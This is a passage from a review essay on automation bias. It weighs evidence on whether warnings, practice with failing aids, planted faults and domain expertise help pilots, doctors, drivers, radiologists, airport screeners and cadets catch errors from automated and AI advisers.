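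It is also possible that the briefing helped, but too little for the study to detect. The study had few crews, and a realistic flight has room for only a few staged failures, whereas each student crew faced twelve. As Skitka notes, the NASA study also had no solo pilots for comparison, which makes it a poor test of whether a second pilot helps but does not affect the comparison between briefings.

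Pilots' performance did depend on how important the event was, which suggests that they were choosing where to direct their attention. This fits the view that people weigh the effort of a check against the loss it might prevent. If so, a general reminder about automation bias would not change much, because it contains no information about which events matter or where the aid is likely to fail.

### "Cannot be prevented"

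Parasuraman and Manzey had both of these studies available when they wrote, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two studies do not support the conclusion that training is useless, though people often quote the sentence that way.

The sentence is correct for the briefings tested if "prevented" means eliminated, since students and pilots both continued to make many errors. If the sentence means that training has no effect, the student experiment contradicts it, because the errors briefing cut commission errors by about a third. The pilot study found no significant effect, but that is weaker evidence of no effect than a precise estimate close to zero would be.

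"Training" is also a broad word for what these researchers tried, which was telling people about the errors and how to avoid them. They did not have people practise detecting wrong instructions until they could do it reliably, or teach them the conditions in which the aid tends to fail. Parasuraman and Manzey knew of other methods, since Manzey had helped run an experiment on failure exposure. They could more accurately have written that a briefing sometimes reduces automation bias but does not reliably prevent it.

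The sentence does give organisations reason to doubt that a reminder is an adequate response to an accident. Before the Royal Majesty ran aground, its officers already had a second receiver and some habit of comparing it with the GPS. A notice telling them to check the GPS against other sources would have been correct and easy to write, but it is hard to believe that they lacked only that instruction.

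### Practice without failures

Briefings may work poorly because supervising is a skill, and people rarely acquire skills by listening. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that "simple practice" does not overcome complacency either. In research using a flight simulation, an hour of practice did not reduce it.

This is slightly surprising if tasks compete for attention, because practice at tracking a target should make tracking easier and leave more attention for monitoring the automation. But people don't necessarily use the freed attention where the job needs it. Similarly, the aid in Skitka's first experiment did not improve the students' tracking.

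Practice with an aid that works correctly can encourage learned carelessness, because trainees find that skipping a check does no harm. The finding also covers only an hour, so it doesn't show how people change over years of supervising.

Metzger, Duley and colleagues (2000) tried to train people's division of attention directly through variable-priority training, in which an instructor repeatedly changes which task people should concentrate on. This is meant to teach them to shift their attention deliberately instead of settling into a fixed pattern. Participants with this training tended to monitor the automation better than others, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance.

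Teaching operators to vary their attention deserves a larger test, because a fixed way of dividing attention may also explain why people monitored automation with constant reliability so poorly in the 1993 flight simulation. An employer can't make a safety system less predictable just to keep its operators alert, but could give them this training. It is less likely to help people who already look at the right readings but fail to take them in.

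### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

The briefings in the older experiments were short, so a longer course might work better. A 2025 trial in Pakistan appears to test this. Its report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

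Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations and conventional sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

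Doctors with the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

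These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases in which the second group also had correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a fall of 29 points. The broader score would have fallen by about 23 points. The fall was probably larger for doctors who actually read the flawed advice.

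So 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The trial registration, *Trust or Verify?*, shows that the researchers planned to randomise only the errors in the advice. The results are equally compatible with untrained doctors losing 50 points on the flawed cases, which would make the course a considerable success, and with them losing 29, which would mean it did nothing.

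The trial also had no group without AI advice, so part of the fall may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial of 60 AI-trained doctors, in which those given access to a language model scored 27.5 percentage points higher on diagnosis than the rest. That gain is slightly larger than the estimated 23-point loss on flawed cases in the later trial. If the cases were similarly difficult, doctors given wrong advice may have done about as well as they would have alone, though this comparison between two trials is only rough.

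Even people close to the research can easily misread such designs. The abstract of a KAUST talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), attributes an improvement of 27.5 points to a course in AI literacy. That figure appears to come from the earlier trial, where everyone took the course and the groups differed only in their access to the model. The abstract also describes the 14-point fall as relative to unassisted doctors, but the comparison group in the trial that found it had correct recommendations from ChatGPT.

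To measure the effect of the course, a trial would need four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each given either correct or flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points among untrained doctors but only 7 among trained ones, the course would have halved the damage. Judging by the precision of the Pakistani trial, researchers would need about 240 doctors to have a good chance of detecting this, but only 44 took part. With 44 doctors divided among four groups, even a very useful course could easily appear to have no effect.

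A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also used only AI-trained doctors, 72 in all. Doctors who saw cues about the model's general accuracy and the likely accuracy of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Unlike Skitka's "Verify" prompt, these cues differed from case to case, so doctors could use them to decide where to look more carefully.

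### Lessons about AI

Many evaluations of AI courses have the same weakness as the Pakistani trials or a worse one. Some researchers test doctors without AI, give them a short course, and then test them again with AI available. Any improvement may come from the course, from the AI or from having taken a similar test before. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through cases with a chatbot. They still could not reliably tell when the AI was helping and when it was misleading them. The pilot had no comparison group that missed the lecture, so we can't tell whether the lecture made them any better at this.

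In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students either to receive a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, or to a control group that did not get the text. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

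The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this share. It did increase under-reliance: the students ignored more of the correct recommendations. One short text cannot represent every kind of AI course, and a teacher who worked through examples with the class might have done better. But organisations often use texts like this because they can send them to everyone.

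A warning may make a person more suspicious of everything the aid produces, or better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Both changes can reduce commission errors, but only the second is a clear improvement. Suppose a reviewer accepts all of an aid's 100 outputs, 5 of which are wrong. After a warning, the reviewer rejects 10% of the outputs but still can't tell which are wrong. On average, the reviewer rejects 0.5 wrong outputs and 9.5 correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 5 to 14. If the reviewer redoes the rejected work by hand and always gets it right, no correct answers are lost, but the reviewer redoes 20 outputs for each error prevented.

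An experiment that includes too many errors can hide the harm done by indiscriminate suspicion, as with the sceptical reviewers of emissions figures. Half of the outputs in the puzzle experiment were wrong, so rejecting 10% at random would remove as many wrong outputs as correct ones and leave the total number of mistakes unchanged. The text failed to help even when indiscriminate suspicion did relatively little harm.

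Skitka's students could quickly check a doubtful instruction against a gauge that was always right. The puzzle solvers could check a doubtful answer only by solving a difficult puzzle themselves, and they might fail. This difference could explain why a warning reduced commission errors among the students but not among the puzzle solvers. It does not explain why a briefing had no measurable benefit for the pilots, who could also check a fire warning against other instruments.

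### When checking makes people more confident

A warning may also prompt people to check without making the check effective. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told all their participants that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one of their two studies, participants read long answers from GPT-4, researched the questions online, and became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The half who had also received guidance from the model on how to do the research became more confident too.

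Everyone received the same warning, so these results don't measure its effect, but they do show how following it can go wrong. A person who starts with a plausible answer may look for pages that support it and find some, because many wrong answers contain a good deal of truth. The search feels like verification, although it has mostly confirmed what the person already believed. The Berlin students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow made a similar mistake with much simpler evidence.

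In their other study, Recchia and colleagues tried a procedure that goes beyond telling people to be careful. They recruited 192 people online to answer difficult questions with two possible answers, with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. These participants were more accurate than the others on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. That is a problem for any organisation that doesn't know which answers are wrong and so has to use the procedure on every question.

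## Whether practising with a failing system works

Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the three clearest experiments on failure exposure, or training with an aid that fails, using AutoCAMS, the space-capsule simulation. The comparison groups knew that the aid could fail but had only seen it succeed, so the experiments measure what exposure adds to a warning.

### Wrong diagnoses during training

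The earliest of the three studies, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), had 24 participants. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might. Later, when using the aid, those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but they still left some checks incomplete.

It is harder to say whether the participants who practised with a failing aid also made fewer commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants, which is five out of 24, followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test. If the groups were equal in size and four of those five had only heard the warning, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly a third of the time. Only a split of five to none would have been reasonably convincing.

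The people who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally checked less, so more checking should prevent some errors. But in the later Berlin experiments, people who checked completely and still followed the aid made about 20% to 60% of the commission errors. The 2008 experiment therefore shows that exposure to failures makes people check more, but not whether it reduces their errors.

### One failure at the start of a session

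In a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, 88 students used an automated system that gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. For half of them, the system had also misdiagnosed the first fault. The other half had seen only correct diagnoses until then. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the final diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%).

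One failure seems to have prevented more than three-quarters of the errors, while Skitka's best briefing prevented about a third. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate rests on 11 errors. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 29 percentage points.

The result also looks weaker when the students are divided by how many correct diagnoses they received before the critical failure. After five correct diagnoses, six of the 22 students who had not experienced an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 who had. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without an earlier failure and two with one accepted it. Nearly all the benefit came from students who met the critical failure within half an hour of the earlier one. The protection may have faded, or the students who worked longer may have made too few errors for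 it to prevent many. The experiment does not show that one failure still protects people 20 diagnoses later.

The results for checking are more encouraging. Among students who worked for the full two hours, those with an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no longer to decide. The difference in checking did not shrink. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

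People can keep checking a machine after they have started to trust it again, so a questionnaire about trust could mislead an employer who wants to know whether a course's effects have worn off. The employer should look at what supervisors do, but the number of checks could also mislead, because students who opened every reading sometimes followed the aid anyway.

### Missed alarms during training

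Bahner and colleagues staged missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the procedure for finding faults. On the first day, everyone practised diagnosing and repairing faults by hand. On the second, they trained with the aid for an hour, and ten faults occurred. For the exposed group, the aid missed two of them. Students had to write down every fault they found, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done. This feedback matters because trainees who miss a fault that triggered no alarm won't learn that the aid failed unless someone tells them.

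Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard a warning (80%) failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with two of the eleven in the exposed group (18%). With groups this small, the effect could be much smaller or larger than 62 points, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

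The aid missed another fault about 20 minutes later. This time 22% of the warned group failed to respond, while the exposed group's rate was again 18%. The exposed group did no better on the second fault than on the first, so the second was probably no easier to notice. More likely, the warned students had learned from the first miss what the exposed group had learned in training.

In this experiment, training let people experience their first automation failure in the classroom instead of on the job. That is very valuable if the first failure on the job would be a disaster. The officers of the Royal Majesty no doubt also became more careful about silent GPS faults, but only after their ship ran aground.

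It is unclear what the exposed students had learned. While the aid reported no fault, they opened about 19 readings a minute and the warned students about 14. If both groups kept up these rates throughout the test, each exposed student made about 460 more clicks than a warned student. Yet students who caught the first fault the aid missed had not looked significantly more often than students who didn't. With so few students, the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference. But the exposed students may also have learned what a fault looks like when the aid doesn't report it, and this may have helped them more than looking often.

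The exposed group had also had more relevant practice, because twice during training they had to find a fault without an alarm while the aid was running. A useful further experiment would give the warned group the same practice with the aid switched off. If those students then did as well as the exposed group, trainers could teach people to find faults by hand without making the aid fail.

Training with missed alarms did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis that the aid gave on the last fault of the session. Of the 23 students, 17 (74%) followed the diagnosis, divided almost equally between the two groups. While the aid was diagnosing correctly, both groups had opened about 60% of the necessary readings. An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit, but it would have detected one as large as the benefit for missed alarms.

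| Source | Failure shown earlier | Failure in the test | Errors without exposure | Errors with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms | First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms | Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms | Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis, after 5 correct ones | 27% | 0% |
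| Reichenbach and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis, after 20 correct ones | 14% | 9% |

### Why the benefit does not carry over

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper of the Berlin group had already found the reverse pattern in a 2006 report on training with wrong diagnoses. Participants who had been exposed to wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they monitored the system no more than others did while the aid was silent. Exposure to one kind of failure seems to protect people against that kind but do little about others.

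One explanation is that the students drew the right conclusion from their training, in which the aid missed two faults but diagnosed the other eight correctly. Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable, since people should trust each function of an aid according to how well it works. However, the training was misleading about how reliable the diagnoses were.

Another explanation is that catching the two failures takes different actions. An alarm prompts the supervisor to check a diagnosis, but nothing prompts a search for a missed fault, so practising one gives no practice at the other. Researchers studying simple warning systems similarly distinguish compliance, acting on a warning, from reliance, taking no precautions when there is none. Missed alarms and false alarms affect compliance and reliance differently, although researchers still disagree about whether the two are fully independent.

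The explanations call for different training. If trainees are drawing conclusions about the aid, an instructor could extend the benefit by telling them that the alarm and the diagnosis depend on the same sensors, so a fault in one is a reason to doubt the other. If they are acquiring separate habits, telling them this would not help, and they would have to practise both. There is some evidence that distrust can spread without such instruction. Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another, unlike in Berlin.

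Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) compared exposure to two kinds of automation failure. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process. The automation worked perfectly for some participants, misdiagnosed faults for others, and failed to detect faults for the rest. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did.

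This fits the Berlin results and shows that the problem does not go away within a week. It also raises the possibility that training with only one kind of failure could do harm. A person who has learned to worry when the aid is silent may feel relieved when it raises an alarm, and accept whatever comes with it. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test and is a good reason not to build a course around missed alarms alone.

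The experiments distinguish between functions of the aid, but failures within a single function may also differ. A trainee who has seen the aid misdiagnose a leaking valve may not be ready for it to misdiagnose a faulty sensor. *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation* (Miller, 2022) proposes an experiment that would help to settle this. Drivers would train in a simulator with an assistance system that both misses hazards and reacts to hazards that aren't there, and would later face some of the same situations and some new ones. The proposal has no results yet, but the question is important for current AI systems because they can be wrong in far more ways than a trainer can stage.

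### Drivers who practise taking over

The closest thing to a replication outside process control comes from driver training. Many new cars can steer and keep their distance from the car ahead, but only in some conditions, and the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Better displays can help only when the car detects a problem. For hazards it does not detect, Ebadi (2020) developed a computer-based course, described in *Improving Drivers’ Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*.

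In the three-stage course, drivers first go through scenarios in which they make mistakes, then receive feedback and an explanation of how to avoid each mistake, and then try again until they master the skill. Ebadi compared this course with reading a user manual and with a placebo course, then tested everyone in a realistic driving simulator. Drivers who had taken the three-stage course took back control more successfully when the automation reached its limits, and they were more aware of the situation around them.

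Ebadi's comparison is good evidence that the course is better than a manual, but weaker evidence that exposure to failures itself helps, because the course combined failures with explanation, feedback and practice. The Berlin experiments separated exposure from warnings more cleanly, but Ebadi's comparison is more useful to most employers, who want to know whether a whole course works.

*Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery* describes a similar combination for an automated car: practice with the system and an explanation of its logic. Training made drivers respond faster and use the pedals fewer times during a takeover. Drivers with the more elaborate training also used the pedals less in later failures than in the first one, so they seem to have kept learning from failures during the test, as the warned students in Berlin did.

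In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated instruction from practice by dividing 48 new drivers into three groups of 16. One group learned only how to operate the system. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility, partly by discussing real crashes. The third received all of this instruction and also practised takeovers.

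Both fuller courses made drivers look at the road and react sooner. Practice also made their steering smoother, reduced long glances away from the road and lowered their sense of workload. Instruction may be enough to make people respond quickly, while practice improves how well they respond. But some of the gains from practice only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers measured many outcomes, so a few of these gains may be due to chance.

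The task also differs. In the cars that Wang and colleagues simulated, the driver may do something else until the car signals for help. The experiment tested how people respond to that signal, so it provides little evidence about omission errors, where no signal comes.

Trust in the automation did not differ among the three groups. Together with the Berlin finding that people kept checking after their distrust had faded, this suggests that trainers need not make people suspicious of a system to improve how they supervise it.

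Training can help only the people who take it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) makes this point about drivers and has studied how to design training that they will use. An airline or a hospital can require its staff to attend a course, but a car maker can hardly require that of its customers.

### Failures that come too often

The aid failed on two of the ten faults in the missed-alarm training. Automation in everyday use can be hundreds of times more reliable. A presentation for the National Academies gives the example of a failure that has a rate of 0.1% across all users and that the typical user never encounters. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, the average run of correct outputs is about 50 times as long as the longest run in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues.

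This creates a dilemma for trainers. By the earlier formula, checking is worthwhile if an error does more harm than *c*/*p*, the cost of a check divided by the chance that the aid is wrong. An error therefore has to be more than five times as bad as a check if the aid is wrong 20% of the time, but more than 1,000 times as bad if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Trainees who expect the aid to fail as often at work as it did in the course will start by checking far too much. If experience corrects that belief, the extra checking may disappear. The same belief may explain some of the benefit found in the laboratory, since the tests followed soon after training and the aid did fail often.

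The students who kept checking after 20 correct diagnoses are evidence against this explanation, but that evidence covers only two hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects take months or years to develop in real jobs and that they cannot tell how much the short time scale affected their results.

Trainers can avoid the dilemma by telling people that the course contains far more failures than the job does, and by giving them the real rate if they know it. What people learn about how failures look and where they are concentrated still applies on the job, however rare failures are there. For example, a supervisor who has practised on the old pumps has good reason to keep checking them, because the aid misses one in 20 there.

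### Rejecting an aid that is right

Exposure might also make people reject correct outputs. The Berlin articles do not report how often exposed students did this, which matters because a student who distrusted every diagnosis would also have avoided the commission error. Decision times did not change in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, so widespread rejection is unlikely. But an unnecessary check in AutoCAMS takes only a few clicks, while elsewhere it may require an hour of an engineer's time or a needless biopsy.

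Teaching drivers about the limitations of automation may discourage them from using it. In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) compared a video about the limitations of driver assistance with one about the driver's responsibility while using it. Interviews suggested that the limitations video made people who had never used such systems less interested in trying them. Krampell and colleagues (2020), as described by Wang and colleagues, also found that awareness of limitations could make drivers less willing to rely on automation.

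In DeGuzman's simulator experiment, drivers who had watched a video about their responsibility took fewer long looks at a distracting task and took over sooner when a conflict might be developing. A video about the system's limitations had no such benefit. All the drivers had a system that reminded them to keep their eyes on the road, so the responsibility video helped beyond what the reminders did.

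These were videos, and drivers who practise with failures may react differently. Catching a failure may make a driver more confident about using the system, whereas watching a video that lists its faults gives them no reason to be. But DeGuzman objects that driver assistance has too many limitations for anyone to learn and remember them all, and this applies equally to practising with failures. Trainers should therefore choose failures that are common, serious or difficult to notice.

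### How long the benefit lasts

There is little evidence on how long the effects of training last. The Berlin students were tested within hours of experiencing a failure. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell waited a week before testing, and the differences in trust produced by the training disappeared during the test. Miller proposes a gap of about a month to give people time to forget.

Testing after a week is a useful start, but many supervisors go a year or more between courses. The training could weaken in that time because people forget what a failure looked like, and because they check the system thousands of times and find nothing wrong. A retest after a month away from the system measures only the forgetting. To measure both effects, researchers would have to test people who had used a working system every day since the course.

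Refresher courses are the obvious remedy when the benefit of training fades, but setting a sensible interval between them requires knowing how fast it fades. An organisation could find out by randomly dividing its newly trained staff into three groups and testing one group after one month, another after three and the last after six. Testing the same people every time would give a misleading answer, because each test with feedback also gives them more practice.

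### Planting faults in live work

An employer can plant faults in everyday work instead of waiting for the next training course. The best-known example is threat image projection in airport security. The software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener has made a decision, a message reveals the test.

The missed-alarm experiment gives an indirect reason to expect planted faults to help with automated aids. The warned students improved greatly after missing one fault during the test, and a planted fault would have given them the same experience. But the planted fault has to imitate a failure of the aid. If an airport's AI system draws a box around every planted gun, the test shows only that screeners follow correct boxes. To test for omission errors, the software must plant a gun without drawing a box around it.

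Planted faults make a check more likely to find something. In the pump example, a supervisor finds one fault in every 187 unflagged pumps. If the employer planted 20 more faults among the unflagged pumps, that would rise to about one in 38 (25 in 956). The supervisor would find more real faults only if the planted ones led them to do more checks. Finding a planted fault has no value in itself, so the employer has to give supervisors a reason to care about it, such as prompt feedback.

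Planted faults also let an employer measure omission errors, which is otherwise nearly impossible where real misses are rare and may never be discovered. A screener who catches four of five planted items could have a true detection rate between about 28% and nearly 100%. A team that catches 80 of 100 probably has a rate between 71% and 87%. An employer can therefore use planted faults to judge how well a department supervises its aid long before it has enough results to judge one person fairly.

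Bainbridge objected that artificial failures would make operators stop trusting the system. Revealing each test straight after the decision partly solves this, because people can then tell planted failures from real ones. But it may also teach screeners to recognise the test images or, worse, lead them to dismiss a real bomb as a test.

Planting wrong recommendations is riskier than planting pictures of guns in baggage X-rays, because a doctor who accepts a planted wrong dose might harm a patient, while a screener who misses a picture has only let an ordinary bag through. The software would have to intercept the prescription before anyone could act on it. If it might fail to do so, the employer should run the tests only in a simulator or on old cases.

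### A training plan for airport screeners

Suppose airport screeners use an AI aid that draws a box around suspected weapons in X-ray images. The screener either clears the bag or sends it to be searched by hand. The aid can miss a weapon or raise a false alarm. It can also miscue, boxing something harmless while the weapon is elsewhere in the bag. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of these two errors with professional screeners. Miscues deserve particular attention because a screener who has dealt with the box may stop looking, as the medical students may have done after a false alert.

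The airport first runs the aid on several thousand stored images with known contents. It might find, for example, that most of the knives the aid missed were lying edge-on beneath a laptop. Screeners then practise without the aid until they pass a test, as the Berlin students did before they worked with theirs. They do this because a screener who can't interpret an image can't see from it that the aid has drawn a box wrongly.

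The exposure session uses 120 images, 30 of which contain a weapon. The aid boxes 18 of the weapons correctly, misses six and miscues on six. It also raises six false alarms on harmless bags. The instructor says at the start that the aid performs much better than this on the job. After each image, the screener learns the correct answer. After each mistake, the screener points out what in the image should have revealed the correct answer, and then tries a similar image. Naming the evidence is meant to prevent screeners from looking without taking in what they see, but no exposure experiment has tested whether it does.

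To find out whether the session works, the airport trains 30 screeners chosen at random and gives the other 30 only a warning, with the full training to follow later. A week after the session, all 60 work through new images in which the aid misses ten weapons, so each group has 300 chances to make an omission error. That is enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 40% to about 29%, though the fall would have to be somewhat larger if some screeners are much better than others. The test also includes miscues, false alarms and a kind of failure that nobody saw in training, and the airport counts how often screeners ignore correct boxes.

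| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Find out where the aid fails | Inferred from the cost of checking |
| Practise without the aid first | Part of the Berlin experiments, but nobody tested its separate effect |
| Train with missed weapons | Tested with missed alarms in process control |
| Train with false alarms and miscues | Inferred from experiments with wrong diagnoses |
| Give feedback and let screeners try again | Tested in driver training as part of a whole course |
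| State the aid's real failure rate | Inferred |
| Test again after a week | Tested with simulated process control |
| Test different screeners after one, three and six months | Inferred, since the rate of forgetting is unknown |
| Plant unboxed weapons in live images | Inferred from learning after a first missed alarm |

After the trial, once all 60 screeners have trained, the airport tests a different group of 20 at one, three and six months. It schedules refreshers for shortly before performance would drop too far. The airport should start planting weapons only after these tests, because each one that a screener misses and then hears about provides more training, which would make the effect of the original session appear to last longer than it did.

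## Whether expertise in the work protects

The airport screeners in the training plan first practise without the aid, because people have to be able to do a job before they can check a machine that does it. If that is right, experts should catch more of an aid's errors than novices do. In most comparisons they do, but they still miss or accept many errors, and years of supervising may weaken the skill that gives them their advantage.

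### Knowing the task and knowing the aid

Supervisors need competence in the underlying task, such as reading an X-ray or telling a friendly aircraft from a hostile missile. They also need to know the aid, including what it responds to, what its modes do and where it tends to fail. Knowledge of the aid helps them decide when to check, but checking takes skill in the underlying task. A supervisor who knows that the aid performs badly on old pumps will inspect the right 80 pumps, but will find nothing if they can't tell a worn bearing from a sound one.

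The share of an aid's errors that a reviewer catches is the share they check multiplied by the share of those they recognise as errors. A reviewer who checks 80% of the wrong outputs and recognises half of those catches 40%. Checking every output would raise this to only 50%, while learning to recognise 90% of the errors they already check would raise it to 72%.

A reviewer with weak skills can also make things worse by checking. Suppose an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100, and the reviewer alone is right in 80. If the reviewer works out every case and always uses their own answer, mistakes rise from 5 to 20. To improve on the aid, the reviewer has to overrule it selectively. Overruling it four times and being right three times would cut mistakes from 5 to 3. But reviewers have to know which of their own judgments to trust to do this, which makes Bainbridge's doubt about people approving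 decisions they could not have made still harder to answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does. Training that aims only to correct biased thinking has had inconsistent results, as one would expect if many doctors who make diagnostic errors have thought carefully but don't know enough.

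Competence in the task is not enough, though. Nearly all the Berlin students who worked by hand diagnosed the critical fault correctly. The students who used the aid had received the same training, yet 43% of them accepted its wrong diagnosis.

### Pilots and radiologists

Singh and colleagues (1998) gave pilots the monitoring task from the 1993 flight simulation. The pilots caught more of the automation's failures than non-pilots had, but they too did worse when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Their experience seems to have improved their monitoring without removing the effect of constant reliability.

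Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found signs of complacency among qualified pilots using a real cockpit system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew to problems. This counters the objection that the simulation was too unlike flying for pilots to use most of what they knew. Experienced air traffic controllers also missed a conflict when their aid was inaccurate. Experts are clearly not immune, but these experiments do not show how much their expertise helped, since pilots and students differ in more than their knowledge of flying.

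In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared people within one profession by asking 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
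|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misclassified over half of these mammograms. The system was new to everyone, so the experienced radiologists knew mammograms well but had no long habit of relying on it.

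The differences in the last column probably combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. If the most experienced radiologists would have been right 70% of the time on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points and correct ones raised it by 12. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. A second reading without suggestions would have settled both questions.

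When the AI's suggestion was right, experience raised radiologists' accuracy by less than three percentage points. For an AI system that was right 95% of the time, the figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of 76.7% for inexperienced radiologists and 80.5% for the most experienced. A hospital manager who looked only at these totals might decide that experience was not worth its cost, although the experienced radiologists did far better when the AI was wrong and a human reviewer was most needed.

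Knowing the aid well may protect people less than knowing the task well. The AI-trained doctors described earlier had spent 20 hours learning about language models, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. But nobody has compared the two kinds of knowledge in the same experiment, which would need participants who knew the task well, the aid well, both, or neither.

### West Point cadets and the public

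Soldiers train for high-stakes decisions, and some now learn about AI as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers chose people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's tail, wing tips and wing taper whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After giving a first answer, most received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. For their main comparison, they used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

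The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). About half of these trials had correct advice, so the percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age and sex, and estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. On either measure, the cadets' rate of commission errors was less than half the public's.

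Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. However, these figures are probably not a good measure of under-reliance. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, the 229 rejections would mean they rejected it nearly nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes trials in which cadets had the right answer from the start and had no reason to switch.

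The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Responding to such information is a good habit for an officer, but it could not make the cadets more accurate here because the two sources were equally likely to be right.

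West Point's training may not explain the difference between the cadets and the public, because the academy selects its students and they choose a military career. The cadets were also more likely to be studying science or engineering (59% against 36%) and to be men (72% against 43%). The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

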